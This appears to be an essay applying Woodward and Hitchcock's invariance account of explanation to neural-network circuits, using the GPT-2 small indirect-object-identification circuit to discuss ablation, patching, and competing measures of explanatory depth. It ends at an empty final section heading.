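# Invariance, stability and explanatory depth of neural network mechanisms

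## Invariant generalizations, circuits and the indirect-object example

In the philosophy of science, an invariant generalization is a rule relating several quantities that still holds when someone intervenes to change them. James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock built a theory of explanation on this notion. In their theory, a rule explains an outcome if it correctly predicts how the outcome would have differed under other conditions, and the explanation is deeper the more such differences it predicts.

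Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what happens inside neural networks. Many of its explanations describe a circuit, a small part of a network that is supposed to produce one particular behaviour. The claim that a circuit produces a behaviour is a claim about what the behaviour depends on, and researchers support it by changing something inside the network and observing the output. Woodward and Hitchcock's theory therefore fits circuits rather well. It also raises the question of what range of changes the claim holds under, which a circuit diagram does not show.

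### Explaining by answering what-if questions

For much of the twentieth century, most philosophers held that explaining an event means deducing it from a law of nature. Woodward and Hitchcock (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I*, offered a counterfactual account instead. A well-known example shows the flaw in the older view. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant; Mr Jones takes them; so Mr Jones fails to get pregnant. The deduction is valid and the generalization has no exceptions, but it doesn't explain why Jones is not pregnant. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, traces the fault to a missing dependence, since Jones would not get pregnant even if he stopped taking the pills.

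Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, write an explanation in a canonical form:

X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ

Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ)

Hence Y = y = g(x₁, …, xₙ)

The top line gives the actual values of the things that do the explaining. The middle line is the rule, and the bottom line applies the rule to those values to get the outcome. Hitchcock and Woodward's modest example is the height of a plant, Y, which depends on how much water (X₁) and fertilizer (X₂) the plant receives:

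Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

Here U stands for unknown sources of error. Suppose a litre of water adds 2 cm, a gram of fertilizer adds 0.5 cm, and U is zero. A plant that got 10 litres and 20 grams is then 30 cm high. The rule is a candidate for an explanation because it also implies that the plant would have been 34 cm high with 12 litres. The rule is not a law of nature, and it may fail for other plants. Hitchcock and Woodward require only that the values be at least roughly true of the plant in question, and that the rule continue to hold under the right kind of change.

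That kind of change is an intervention. For a variable X and an outcome Y, Woodward requires that the intervention alone account for the change in X, that it affect Y only through X, and that it be uncorrelated with Y's other causes. Watering the plant with a high-pressure hose fails the test, because the jet also damages the plant. Woodward's standard illustration is a barometer. Falling air pressure lowers the reading and also brings the storm, so low readings and storms occur together. If someone moves the dial to a randomly chosen reading and nails it there, the dial no longer follows the air pressure. Storms still come when they would have come anyway, so the rule that a storm follows a low reading no longer holds.

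The definition uses causal terms throughout, and Woodward concedes that it cannot reduce causation to something simpler. He denies that it is viciously circular. Checking whether a change in X is an intervention requires knowing how the change came about and what else affects Y, but it does not require already knowing whether X affects Y.

A testing intervention is an intervention for which the rule implies a different outcome from the actual one. Giving the plant two more litres of water qualifies, because the rule then implies a height of 34 cm instead of 30. Swapping a litre of water for four grams of fertilizer does not, at least with the numbers above, because the rule implies the same height before and after. If a rule had passed only checks like the second, we would not have learned from it how to make the plant taller or shorter.

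Roughly speaking, a rule needs to survive only one testing intervention to explain anything, meaning that it correctly predicts what happens when somebody changes X. The threshold can be this low because accidental generalizations fail every such test, as does the barometer generalization, even though any true generalization holds under many other changes. Woodward's example of an accidental generalization is "All the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes", which would have stayed true if Mars had been somewhere else that day. But putting a penny in the pocket would not turn it into a dime. Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, insists that a generalization is not explanatory just because it holds when irrelevant things change.

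This may seem too permissive, since the plant rule breaks down in a flood or, in an example from Woodward's *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997), if somebody heats the plant to 1000°C. Woodward replies that Coulomb's law of electric force also breaks down, at distances small enough for quantum effects to matter, and that the two differ only in degree. I think he is right, but his reply has a drawback.

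A single well-behaved experiment on one part of a network is enough to make a circuit explanatory in this sense. This threshold is low, so the more interesting question is how far an account exceeds it, and answering that requires a measure of depth.

### A sentence for GPT-2 small to finish

The best-studied circuit in a language model performs a narrow task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, does this. They generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filled with random names, places and objects.

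A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a raw score called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. GPT-2 small's average logit difference over 100,000 prompts was 3.56. On a prompt with that difference, the correct name is about 35 times (e to the power 3.56) as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

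Using a different measure, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task at roughly 80%. This need not conflict with the earlier figure, since a model can rank Mary above John and still rank some third word above both. In Wang and colleagues' data, the correct name received an average probability of only 49%.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the IOI work among the studies that extended circuit research to language models. The work is now old, and GPT-2 small was already orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of 2022. But researchers have repeatedly returned to the task, which makes it a good example of what happens to circuit claims when people test them.

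### The network as a graph

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It keeps a running list of numbers for each token in the text, and these lists together make up the residual stream. At the start, the stream encodes only each token and its position. Every later component reads from the stream and adds its output to it.

The two main kinds of component are attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. An attention head moves information from one token's position in the text to another's. Its queries and keys determine which earlier tokens it draws on, or "attends to", and another part of the head determines what it copies from them. An MLP block processes each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each, 144 in total. If x is the stream as it enters an attention layer and h₁(x), …, h₁₂(x) are the outputs of that layer's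 heads, the stream leaves the layer as x + h₁(x) + … + h₁₂(x).

Because everything passes through this one running sum, a researcher can draw the network as a graph. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge runs from one component to a later one that reads the first one's output. A circuit is a subgraph, made up of some of the nodes and some of the edges. Wang and colleagues instead treated each head at each token position as a separate node.

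The philosophers' vocabulary applies to circuits with little change. In a separate paper on mechanisms, Woodward describes a mechanism as a set of parts that can in principle be changed independently of each other, and whose behaviour conforms to generalizations that are invariant under interventions. A circuit is a proposal about which parts those are. The X's of the canonical form are then the activations of the circuit's components (their outputs on a given input), and Y is the logit difference.

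### Switching components off and swapping their values

Ablation replaces a component's activation with something uninformative. The crudest choice is zero. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, and they suggest this is because later components may rely on the average value of an activation as a constant offset. In Woodward's terms, setting a head to zero is a good intervention on its activation but a poor one on the information about names that the activation carries, because it also removes the offset.

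Wang and colleagues therefore used mean ablation, which replaces the head's activation with its average over a set of reference prompts. Averaging over ordinary IOI prompts would preserve whatever those prompts share, including the fact that some name occurs twice, which is half the solution. So they averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, like "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". They also averaged within each template to preserve the grammar.

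Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one the model actually produced on a different input. It takes three runs. The researcher first runs the original, clean prompt and stores every activation, then runs a corrupted prompt that lacks the crucial signal. The third run repeats one of these with a single component's activation taken from the other, while the model computes everything downstream as normal. Putting a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary, and putting a clean value into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) lists interchange interventions, causal mediation analysis and causal tracing among the technique's other names.

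Wang and colleagues also devised a narrower version, path patching, which changes what a head sends along chosen routes and leaves its other routes unchanged. This let them test whether a head affects the output directly or only through other heads.

### The original IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-2 small carries out a simple procedure:

1. Identify all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
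2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Wang and colleagues found the heads responsible by working backwards from the output. They used path patching from each head directly to the logits and found three late-layer heads, called name mover heads, whose corruption sharply lowered the logit difference. At the end of the sentence, these heads attend mostly to the indirect object, and they copy what they attend to. To check the copying, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For all three heads, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

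To find what steers the name movers towards Mary, Wang and colleagues used path patching again, this time on the name movers' queries. They found four S-inhibition heads (S for subject). These heads attend to the second "John", and their output turns the name movers' attention away from John. When Wang and colleagues corrupted this path for all four heads at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to Mary.

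The S-inhibition heads get their information from heads that detect the repeated name. Duplicate token heads, active at the second "John", attend to the first one. Induction heads detect the repetition indirectly, by attending to the token just after the first "John", where previous token heads have stored information about the token before it. The circuit also includes negative name mover heads, which push against the correct answer, perhaps to hedge against confident mistakes, and backup name mover heads, which take over when a researcher knocks out the regular ones. In total, the circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, though the abstract for *Interpretability in the Wild* on the ICLR conference site gives the number as 28.

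One experiment is a particularly clear example of a what-if question about a network's internals. The heads that detect the repetition could be passing on which name occurs twice, or where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with altered position information, and the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Then they patched in outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, which produced less than 8% of that drop. If the rule is that the answer depends on the position these heads signal, the first patch is a testing intervention, and the rule passes the test. The second patch leaves the position unchanged, so the rule implies no change in the logit difference, and the small drop rules out the rival rule that the answer depends on the name itself.

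### Scoring and comparing circuits

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside their circuit except the MLP blocks. The average logit difference fell from 3.56 to about 3.10, a gap of 0.46, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. The ideal is 100%, but a circuit can exceed that, for instance if it omits heads that push against the right answer.

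A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, was about as faithful as the full one, so a good faithfulness score doesn't show that a circuit includes every relevant head. Wang and colleagues therefore added a harder requirement, completeness, which means that the circuit and the model should still perform alike when the same heads are removed from both. They did for randomly chosen sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But the circuit failed the hardest test, a search for the most damaging sets. Wang and colleagues reported that some of these sets made the two differ by as much as 3.09, which is (by coincidence) also 87% of the original logit difference.

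Researchers usually compare two circuits by computing their structural overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts the circuits share divided by the number of distinct parts in the two combined. If one circuit has 8 heads and another has 10, with 6 in common, together they contain 8 + 10 − 6 = 12 distinct heads, so the index is 6/12 = 0.5. Identical circuits score 1 and circuits with no parts in common score 0. The index doesn't measure what the parts do, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits that differ in structure yet appear to perform the same computation.

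Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, so there are now programs that do it. ACDC, from Conmy and colleagues' *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), works backwards from the output, patching one edge at a time and discarding those that make little difference. EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), estimates the effect of every edge at once from gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes. The researcher then keeps the highest-scoring edges. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), for example, keeps the fewest needed to reach 80% of the model's performance.

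### Invariance, stability and scope

"Robust" could mean at least three things when applied to the IOI circuit, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The claim might be that the rule still holds when the variables it mentions change. If we replace the output of the S-inhibition heads with their output on another prompt, the rule still gives the right logit difference. This is invariance, and on Woodward and Hitchcock's theory it is what makes the circuit explanatory at all.

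The claim might instead be that the rule is stable, meaning that it still holds when things it does not mention change. The three-step procedure does not mention stores or drinks, so it should also hold for parks and letters, and perhaps for sentences built quite differently. The background conditions also include other parts of the network. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks out of their circuit. Knocking out any single block after the first did little harm, but GPT-2 small could no longer do the task when all of those later blocks were knocked out. Their account of the heads therefore holds only when the MLP blocks are mostly working.

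Finally, the claim might be that the same rule applies to other networks, which is a claim about scope. Wang and colleagues had little evidence on this. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, a larger model in the same family, they again found a small set of heads that directly affect the output, but not all of these heads attend to the two names as the name movers do.

Scope is the property most easily mistaken for explanatory depth. Hitchcock and Woodward compare a neural circuit found in animals as different as snails and humans with one found only in a single species of snail. The rules for the first circuit have far wider scope. Yet the rules for both may hold under exactly the same interventions on neural structure, in which case the widespread circuit explains no individual animal's behavior more deeply. By the same reasoning, if an IOI circuit were found in every language model, it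 would not explain GPT-2 small any better, but researchers could apply the account to a new model with less additional work.

Whether an experiment tests invariance or stability depends on which variables the rule includes, so the list of variables has to be fixed before the experiment can be classified. Galileo's law relates the height of a fall to its duration and leaves the earth's mass in the background, while Newton's laws include that mass as a variable. Making the earth heavier is therefore a change of background for Galileo's law but an intervention on a variable for Newton's. Similarly, a researcher who adds the MLP blocks to the IOI graph as nodes turns them from background into variables.

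Woodward often uses "stable" loosely, for any relationship that continues to hold under some change. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) give it a narrower sense, on which a relationship is stable if it holds under all testing interventions that move the variables to new values within some neighbourhood of their actual ones. They introduce this sense to exclude a doctored version of Galileo's law, with extra terms that vanish at a handful of chosen heights. The doctored law gives the right answer at those heights and wrong answers everywhere between, and they compare it to a broken watch that is exactly right twice a day. They conclude that it explains nothing, so a relationship can hold under a testing intervention and still not be explanatory. Patching replaces the activation on one prompt with the activation on another, so a rule can hold for both activations without anyone having checked the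 values in between.

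## Choosing a measure of explanatory depth

Two accounts of the IOI circuit can both hold under a testing intervention and still differ in how much they explain. Hitchcock and Woodward advise asking which one answers more what-if questions. But "more" can mean several different advantages, and an account can have one without the others. Several philosophers also think the advice favors the wrong explanations. One of their objections is especially serious for neural networks, because the advice seems to make the full set of weights (the numbers a network learns in training) the deepest explanation of everything the network does.

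### Seven ways to be more invariant

Hitchcock and Woodward list seven ways in which one generalization can be more invariant than a rival that explains the same outcome. The simplest is greater accuracy. Galileo's law of free fall gives the distance an object falls in t seconds as h = 4.9t² metres. A version with a better value for local gravity is more accurate over the same heights. The accuracy of a circuit claim is how closely the predicted logit difference matches the measured one over a fixed set of patches.

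A generalization can also hold over a wider range. Newton's laws work at speeds far below that of light, and special relativity also works at much higher speeds. Special relativity is slightly more accurate at low speeds too, and greater accuracy and wider range often come together. A circuit claim has a wider range than its rival if it gives the right logit difference for activations patched in from a greater variety of prompts.

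When neither range contains the other, it matters where the actual value lies. If one rule holds only when someone lowers X, and another holds when someone lowers or raises it, Hitchcock and Woodward think it may be reasonable to prefer the second. Ablation removes a head's contribution, so a researcher who has used only ablation doesn't know whether the circuit claim would still hold if the contribution doubled.

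The range should also have no gaps around the actual value, which is where the doctored version of Galileo's law fails. Hitchcock and Woodward call that law "Goodmanized", after Nelson Goodman, a philosopher known for contrived predicates that fit all the evidence so far and then go wrong. Written out, it is:

h + (h − h₀)(h − h₁) … (h − hₙ) = at²

The object actually fell from height h₀. Whenever h is one of the listed heights, one of the brackets is zero, so the product is zero and the doctored law reduces to Galileo's law. Suppose a is 4.9 and the listed heights are 10, 20 and 30 metres. For a fall from 20 metres, the doctored law gives the correct time of about 2.0 seconds. For a fall from 15 metres, the product is 5 × (−5) × (−15) = 375, and the law gives 8.9 seconds instead of 1.7. For 25 metres, it makes t² negative, so it has no real solution for the time.

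Adding brackets lets the doctored law pass any number of testing interventions, which is why Hitchcock and Woodward require a rule to hold throughout a neighbourhood of the actual values. To apply this to a circuit, a researcher can patch in blends of the clean and corrupted activations, starting with 90% of one and 10% of the other, and check the prediction for each blend. The requirement is harder to apply to discrete variables, because there is nothing halfway between "Mary occurs twice" and "John occurs twice", and a blend of two activations may be something that no sentence would produce.

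The next advantage is that a generalization holds however a variable gets its value. The plant rule from Hitchcock and Woodward's earlier example uses only the total amount of water. This variable is too coarse, because a plant that gets all its water on the last day of the growing season will not grow tall. Hitchcock and Woodward replace it with separate variables for the water received each week. "Head switched off" is similarly coarse, because zeroing a head and mean-ablating it can have different effects.

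Hitchcock and Woodward are more cautious about insensitivity to background conditions, since even accidental generalizations hold under many different conditions. They argue that when this insensitivity is interesting, it is because the generalization already includes the relevant factors as variables. For a circuit, the corresponding question is whether a claim about it still holds when the wording of the prompt or the rest of the network changes.

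The remaining way to deepen an explanation is to make a background factor explicit, which they call "perhaps the most fundamental way". One of their examples is the Hardy-Weinberg law. If two variants of a gene have frequencies p and q, the three possible combinations have frequencies p², 2pq and q² in the next generation. This holds only if mating is random and there is no migration, mutation or natural selection. Population geneticists have more complicated equations that treat such factors as variables. Wang and colleagues' backup name movers are a similar background factor in the IOI circuit. Leaving them out (along with the negative heads) barely changed the circuit's faithfulness, but we need them to explain what happens when someone knocks out the regular name movers. Two circuits with the same faithfulness score can therefore differ in depth.

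These advantages can conflict. A physiological theory of plant growth would include many more variables than water and fertilizer, yet it might predict the heights of actual plants less accurately. Hitchcock and Woodward accept that depth has more than one dimension, but they don't say how to weigh accuracy against the others.

### Counting interventions

On Woodward and Hitchcock's account, a deeper generalization answers a "greater range" of what-if questions. *Invariance and Explanatory Depth*, a short paper on that account, argues that this range cannot be compared by counting, because the relevant interventions include merely possible ones that nobody will ever perform. Suppose the rule connecting the position of a car's gear stick to the gear the car is in holds under one particular movement of the driver's hand. If possibilities are dense, as the philosopher David Lewis held, infinitely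 many other possible movements differ from this one by as little as you like, and the rule holds under those too. Every explanatory generalization is then invariant under infinitely many interventions, so counting would make them all equally deep.

Counting positions of the stick instead of movements of the hand would give a small number, but this doesn't help with a continuous variable such as temperature. Activations are not strictly continuous, because a computer stores them with limited precision. But a single head in GPT-2 small computes 64 numbers for each token, and at 32 bits each they have up to 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible settings, or about 10⁶¹⁶, so counting them would teach us little.

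A better reply is to call one range wider than another when it contains the other. There are infinitely many heights both between 0 and 10 metres and between 0 and 20 metres, but the second range contains the first. Hitchcock and Woodward define a wider range this way in their list. The drawback is that many pairs of generalizations can't be ranked, because neither range contains the other. *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability* (Imbert 2013) quotes a passage in which Woodward accepts this. For example, if one IOI account predicts only the effects of patching name movers, and another predicts only the effects of patching S-inhibition heads, neither is deeper.

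To put a number on explanatory depth, a researcher has to decide how much weight to give each intervention. In *Measuring causal specificity*, Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues use information theory to measure specificity, which is roughly how finely the settings of a cause control its effect. They show that specificity isn't well defined without a probability distribution over those settings. Suppose a position signal in a network has two settings, and each reliably produces a different answer. If a researcher chooses each setting half the time, learning the setting removes one bit of uncertainty about the answer. If the researcher chooses one of them 90% of the time, it removes only 0.47 bits, although the network hasn't changed. Any score of the form "the account predicted 90% of interventions correctly", including interchange accuracy, which scores predictions about swapped activations,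 also depends on how the researcher chose the interventions and means little unless they report that as well.

Woodward suggests that some interventions matter more than others, depending on the context. *Invariance and Explanatory Depth* responds with two rules that explain why some water in a freezer is frozen. One cites a cause proportional to the effect, with no more and no less detail than the effect requires. That rule seems to explain more, even though the other can be used to answer questions that are at least as important and more varied. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018) give a similar numerical example in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*. In a room at −17.3 °C, the fact that the temperature is below freezing explains the ice better than a rule that gives the water's state at every exact temperature.

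The conflict is smaller than it looks. The detailed rule adds only whether the water would be frozen or liquid at other temperatures, which anyone who knows the freezing point could work out from the simple rule. Still, the case exposes a weakness in Hitchcock and Woodward's list. By its criteria, a rule is no worse for including detail that the outcome doesn't depend on.

### Why the full set of weights wins

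Weslake (2010) builds a general objection on this weakness in *Explanatory Depth*. The laws of fundamental physics are as accurate as any, hold under the widest range of interventions, have no gaps, and treat nothing as a background condition. An explanation from fundamental physics will therefore count as deeper than one from biology or economics, however we weigh the kinds of invariance. Weslake finds this unacceptable because scientists in other fields often seem to explain things better than a physicist could by following every particle.

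The main example comes from Woodward. A gas expands into a larger volume while a heater keeps its temperature constant, and we want to explain the new pressure. We could in principle follow each of about 6 × 10²³ molecules through all its collisions, or we could use the ideal gas law, PV = nRT. Woodward prefers the gas law, arguing that the molecular explanation omits the conditions under which the pressure would have been different. Weslake replies that it doesn't omit them, since the laws of collision let us calculate the pressure for any other starting arrangement of the molecules, and these calculations are also the justification for the gas law.

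Physicists cannot in practice track 10²³ molecules, so in physics the objection is only theoretical. It is a practical matter for neural networks, because anyone can download the weights of GPT-2 small and compute its exact output for any prompt and any setting of its activations. This computation holds however the activations were set, and it treats no component as a background condition. By comparison, Wang and colleagues' circuit falls 0.46 short of the model's average logit difference even when no one intervenes on the heads inside it. If invariance were the only measure of depth, running GPT-2 small would count as the deepest explanation of how it identifies indirect objects.

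It is hard to say where this argument goes wrong, though most interpretability researchers would regard its conclusion as absurd. Running the model fits the canonical form of an explanation, with actual values, a function and an outcome, and it holds under every testing intervention on the model's activations. It can also cover changes to the weights, because the program can treat them as variables too. Almost the only questions it doesn't answer are about causes outside the network, such as what the weights would have been after different training.

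*Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* quotes Woodward's point that higher-level variables can often capture the differences that matter at a lower level with little loss. This shows that a circuit might explain almost as much as the weights, but we were looking for a respect in which it explains more.

One candidate is usefulness to people. Saatsi (2022), in *Explanatory Power*, separates a factive dimension, how an explanation relates to the world, from a pragmatic one, how it relates to the people who use it to understand things. The full weights do as well as possible on the factive dimension but very badly on the pragmatic one, because nobody can reason through 124 million numbers. In six studies with 2,364 participants, *Building compressed causal models of the world* found that people favour a compressed causal model as long as the information it leaves out doesn't bear on decisions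 they expect to make. This preference is a good reason to look for circuits, but measuring depth by usefulness makes a circuit's depth depend on who is asking and why.

Weslake wants a more objective answer and proposes abstraction, which is the degree to which a whole explanation, meaning a rule together with its particular values, applies to a range of possible situations. The laws governing molecules apply to everything, but the molecular explanation of a gas's pressure includes the exact starting position of every molecule, so it fits only one type of system. The gas-law explanation fits every system with the same volume, temperature and amount of gas. Weslake doubts that a numerical measure of abstraction could be justified and settles for a partial ordering, in which one explanation is more abstract than another if it applies in every possible situation where the other applies, and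 in some where the other does not.

A measure of depth based on generality is easy to inflate. Newton's laws joined to the gas law with an "or" apply to both planets and gases, but the combination explains neither any better. Weslake therefore counts only the generality an explanation can have without redundant parts. By the same rule, bundling the IOI circuit with a circuit for arithmetic would not deepen our understanding of either task.

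Measuring depth by abstraction favors circuits over full weights. An explanation from the full weights fits only one possible network, GPT-2 small, whereas one in terms of name movers and S-inhibition heads fits any possible network with heads that play those roles, whatever its other weights. But a more abstract explanation must apply wherever the detailed one does, and the circuit fits GPT-2 small only approximately. Whether the circuit explanation is more abstract therefore depends on how much error we allow.

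Weslake also thinks it is only contingently true that scientists can make explanations more abstract while losing little invariance, so it may not hold for neural networks. Potochnik (2010), in *Levels of Explanation Reconceived*, goes further and argues that we cannot assume higher-level explanations are more general than lower-level ones, or general in a way that helps to explain. Researchers have to check this for each circuit by measuring how much predictive accuracy they lose when they omit details.

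### Explanations of why the outcome would have been the same

Imbert has a different complaint about surplus detail, which is that it is irrelevant. The example is Kepler's law of areas: a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Let r be the planet's position relative to the sun, v its velocity, m its mass, and F the force on it. Its angular momentum is L = m(r × v), and the line sweeps out area at the rate |L|/2m. Newton's second law gives

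dL/dt = r × F

Gravity pulls the planet straight towards the sun, so F lies along r and r × F is zero. L and the rate at which the line sweeps out area are therefore constant. We can use the same equation to work out how that rate would change if the force were not directed at the sun, so this explanation lets us answer many what-if questions.

But the argument needs only part of Newton's second law, namely that a force changes a planet's momentum by some amount along the direction of the force. If the change were aF instead of F, for any number a, the product would still be zero. Imbert prefers this sparser explanation because it shows that the exact strength of the effect makes no difference to the law of areas. Hitchcock and Woodward's approach cannot rank it above the fuller explanation, because the fuller one covers sideways forces, the sparser one covers worlds where Newton's law is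 false, and neither range contains the other.

Imbert proposes to measure depth by strict invariance, the range of circumstances in which an explanation's premises hold and the outcome is therefore still the same. The relevant question is then whether the outcome would still have occurred, rather than how it would have changed. The two standards conflict because an explanation needs more information to show how the outcome would have changed, and each piece of information added to its premises narrows the circumstances in which they are all true. Strict invariance cannot be the only standard either because, as Imbert admits, it would then make every fact the best explanation of itself.

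Which standard to use depends on what we are trying to explain. The exact strength of each name mover is mostly irrelevant to why GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John", so an explanation of that is better without it. But we need those strengths to explain why the logit difference on some prompt is 3.56 rather than 2. Imbert likewise concedes that the choice depends on one's purpose. Someone who wants to steer light through optical fibres needs to know how changes alter the outcome, whereas someone hoping to see a green flash at sunset needs to know which conditions don't matter. A researcher should therefore decide whether a circuit is meant to explain the choice of a name or the size of a logit difference before asking how deep the explanation is.

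Azhar and Loeb (2020), in *Finely tuned models sacrifice explanatory depth*, turn a related idea into a formula. They regard an explanation as shallow if the outcome would have been different had the model's parameters been slightly different. For each parameter i, let Δᵢ be the whole range of values it could take and vᵢ the part of that range, around the actual value, over which the outcome stays roughly the same. Fine-tuning and depth are then

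Gᵢ = log₁₀(Δᵢ / vᵢ)

D = 1 / [(1 + G₁)(1 + G₂) … (1 + Gₙ)]

D is 1 if the outcome doesn't depend on any parameter, and approaches 0 as the outcome becomes more sensitive to any of them. Azhar and Loeb use it to compare two explanations of why space is so close to flat today. In the big-bang model of the early 1970s, the density of the early universe had to match a critical value to within roughly one part in 10⁵². If that density could have been up to ten times the critical value, the formula gives a depth of about 0.02. Adding a sufficiently long period of cosmic inflation, or extremely fast expansion, raises the depth to nearly 1.

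For a circuit, the parameter could be the strength of a head's output. Suppose we consider strengths from 0 to 10 times normal, and the model still answers "Mary" at any strength between 0.5 and 1.5 times normal. Then G is log₁₀(10/1) = 1 and D is 0.5. A second, equally sensitive head would reduce D to 0.25. If we had considered strengths up to 100 times normal, D for the first head alone would have been 1/3. Azhar and Loeb acknowledge that the choice of these ranges is partly subjective.

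Their second example is more worrying because the measured depth fell even though the model got no worse. They drew random samples from an exponential distribution and used a model of the correct form to explain the samples' averages. In one series of trials, the depth of this explanation fell from 0.578 with 100 samples to 0.222 with ten million. More data had narrowed the margin of error, so smaller changes in the parameter were enough to miss the target. For the same reason, a circuit would score lower if a researcher demanded a more precise match to the logit difference. The formula is therefore safe only for comparing accounts of the same outcome at the same precision.

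Michael Strevens's theory also removes detail, starting with a true causal model that entails the event and making it more abstract until it strikes the best balance between generality, cohesion and accuracy. Generality is the range of possible systems the model fits. Cohesion requires, roughly, that those systems all produce the event in causally similar ways, and accuracy is how closely the event the model entails resembles the one that happened. Cohesion would be a useful check on circuit claims, because it would count against the account "either the name movers or the backup name movers write the answer" if the two groups of heads turned out to work differently. But Strevens provides no precise scale for the three qualities and no formula for weighing them, so two researchers could start from the same network and stop at different circuits.

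Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski don't try to combine everything into one measure. They distinguish five dimensions of explanatory power:

- non-sensitivity, which is how well the explanation survives changes in background conditions
- precision, which is how finely it specifies the outcome
- factual accuracy
- integration with the rest of our knowledge
- cognitive salience, which is how easily people can follow the explanation and reason with it

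They accept that these dimensions often conflict. The full weights do worst on cognitive salience, which belongs to the pragmatic side of Saatsi's division.

Information theory offers a way to measure sensitivity to background conditions. Some of the researchers who worked on specificity later distinguished the stability of a causal relationship from the range over which it is invariant. They relate that range to specificity, while stability concerns how much other variables affect the relationship between one cause and one effect. In the IOI circuit, a researcher could measure how much the effect of patching an S-inhibition head depends on the activity of the MLP blocks. As with specificity, the result would depend on which settings the researcher samples and how often.

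### Breadth and guidance

Blanchard and colleagues argue that stability under changes of background is really two separate virtues.

Suppose that a gene makes people take risks, and that Mary, who has it, went bungee-jumping yesterday. We could explain this with the generalization "the gene causes bungee-jumping", but that holds only where people can afford to bungee-jump and live near somewhere to do it. The generalization "the gene causes risk-taking" has more breadth, which means that it holds in all of those background conditions and in many others.

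Low-density cholesterol is a major risk factor for heart disease, while high-density cholesterol is largely harmless. "High low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" is a better generalization than "high cholesterol causes heart disease" because it has more guidance, meaning that it specifies a condition the other needs but leaves out. It isn't broader, since only low-density cholesterol causes the disease and both generalizations are therefore true of exactly the same cases.

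We can improve an unreliable circuit claim by broadening it or by making it more guiding. Take the claim that the S-inhibition heads make GPT-2 small answer with the indirect object. To broaden it, we might say that these heads turn attention away from whatever position the earlier heads signal. If right, this claim should also hold in sentences that have no indirect object. To make the original claim more guiding, we might add "provided that the later MLP blocks are mostly working". The claim would be true in the same cases as before, but a reader would know which cases they are.

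Blanchard and colleagues conclude that, on Hitchcock and Woodward's theory, only guidance makes an explanation deeper. Making a background factor explicit is a form of guidance, and it adds depth because the new variable lets us answer new what-if questions. They use a medical example to show that breadth adds no depth. Pregnancy and smoking can each cause a pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lung) by causing thrombosis, so "thrombosis causes embolisms" is broader than "pregnancy causes embolisms". But neither answers more what-if questions than the other, because the first answers questions about what would have happened without the thrombosis and the second about what would have happened without the pregnancy.

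Hitchcock and Woodward list indifference to background, but they claim that every interesting case of it comes from including more factors as variables. The embolism example is a counterexample. The thrombosis generalization has no more variables than its rival, but it holds in more circumstances because it cites a later link in the causal chain. Blanchard and colleagues find the opposite gap in Ylikoski and Kuorikoski's theory. Its non-sensitivity amounts to breadth, but none of its five dimensions explains why the statement about low-density cholesterol is better.

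Whether breadth or guidance is more valuable depends on what the generalization is for. A scientist who wants fewer embolisms in the whole population should look for a broad cause such as thrombosis. A doctor designing a test for pregnant patients needs to know the conditions in which pregnancy leads to an embolism. Blanchard and colleagues also describe a case where gaining one means losing some of the other. A drug usually cures patients who have one variant of a gene, but it cures some patients with another variant and makes others worse, in a pattern too complicated to describe. "The drug causes recovery" covers all the patients who benefit. Restricting it to the first variant excludes some of them, but protects those whom the drug would harm.

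The distinction also clarifies what we gain by tracing a circuit's intermediate steps. One benefit is breadth, because a later step may work whatever triggered it, as thrombosis does. But Blanchard and colleagues point out that learning a mechanism is often valuable without this benefit. Chemical messengers hardly ever cross the gap between two neurons unless a neuron has released them, so describing the crossing separately doesn't reveal a broader generalization, but it does reveal what could stop the signal, such as a drug already occupying the receptors on the other side. Similarly, once we know that the name movers depend on a position signal from the S-inhibition heads, we know one way the model could fail and can look for prompts that corrupt the signal.

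### Which measure to use

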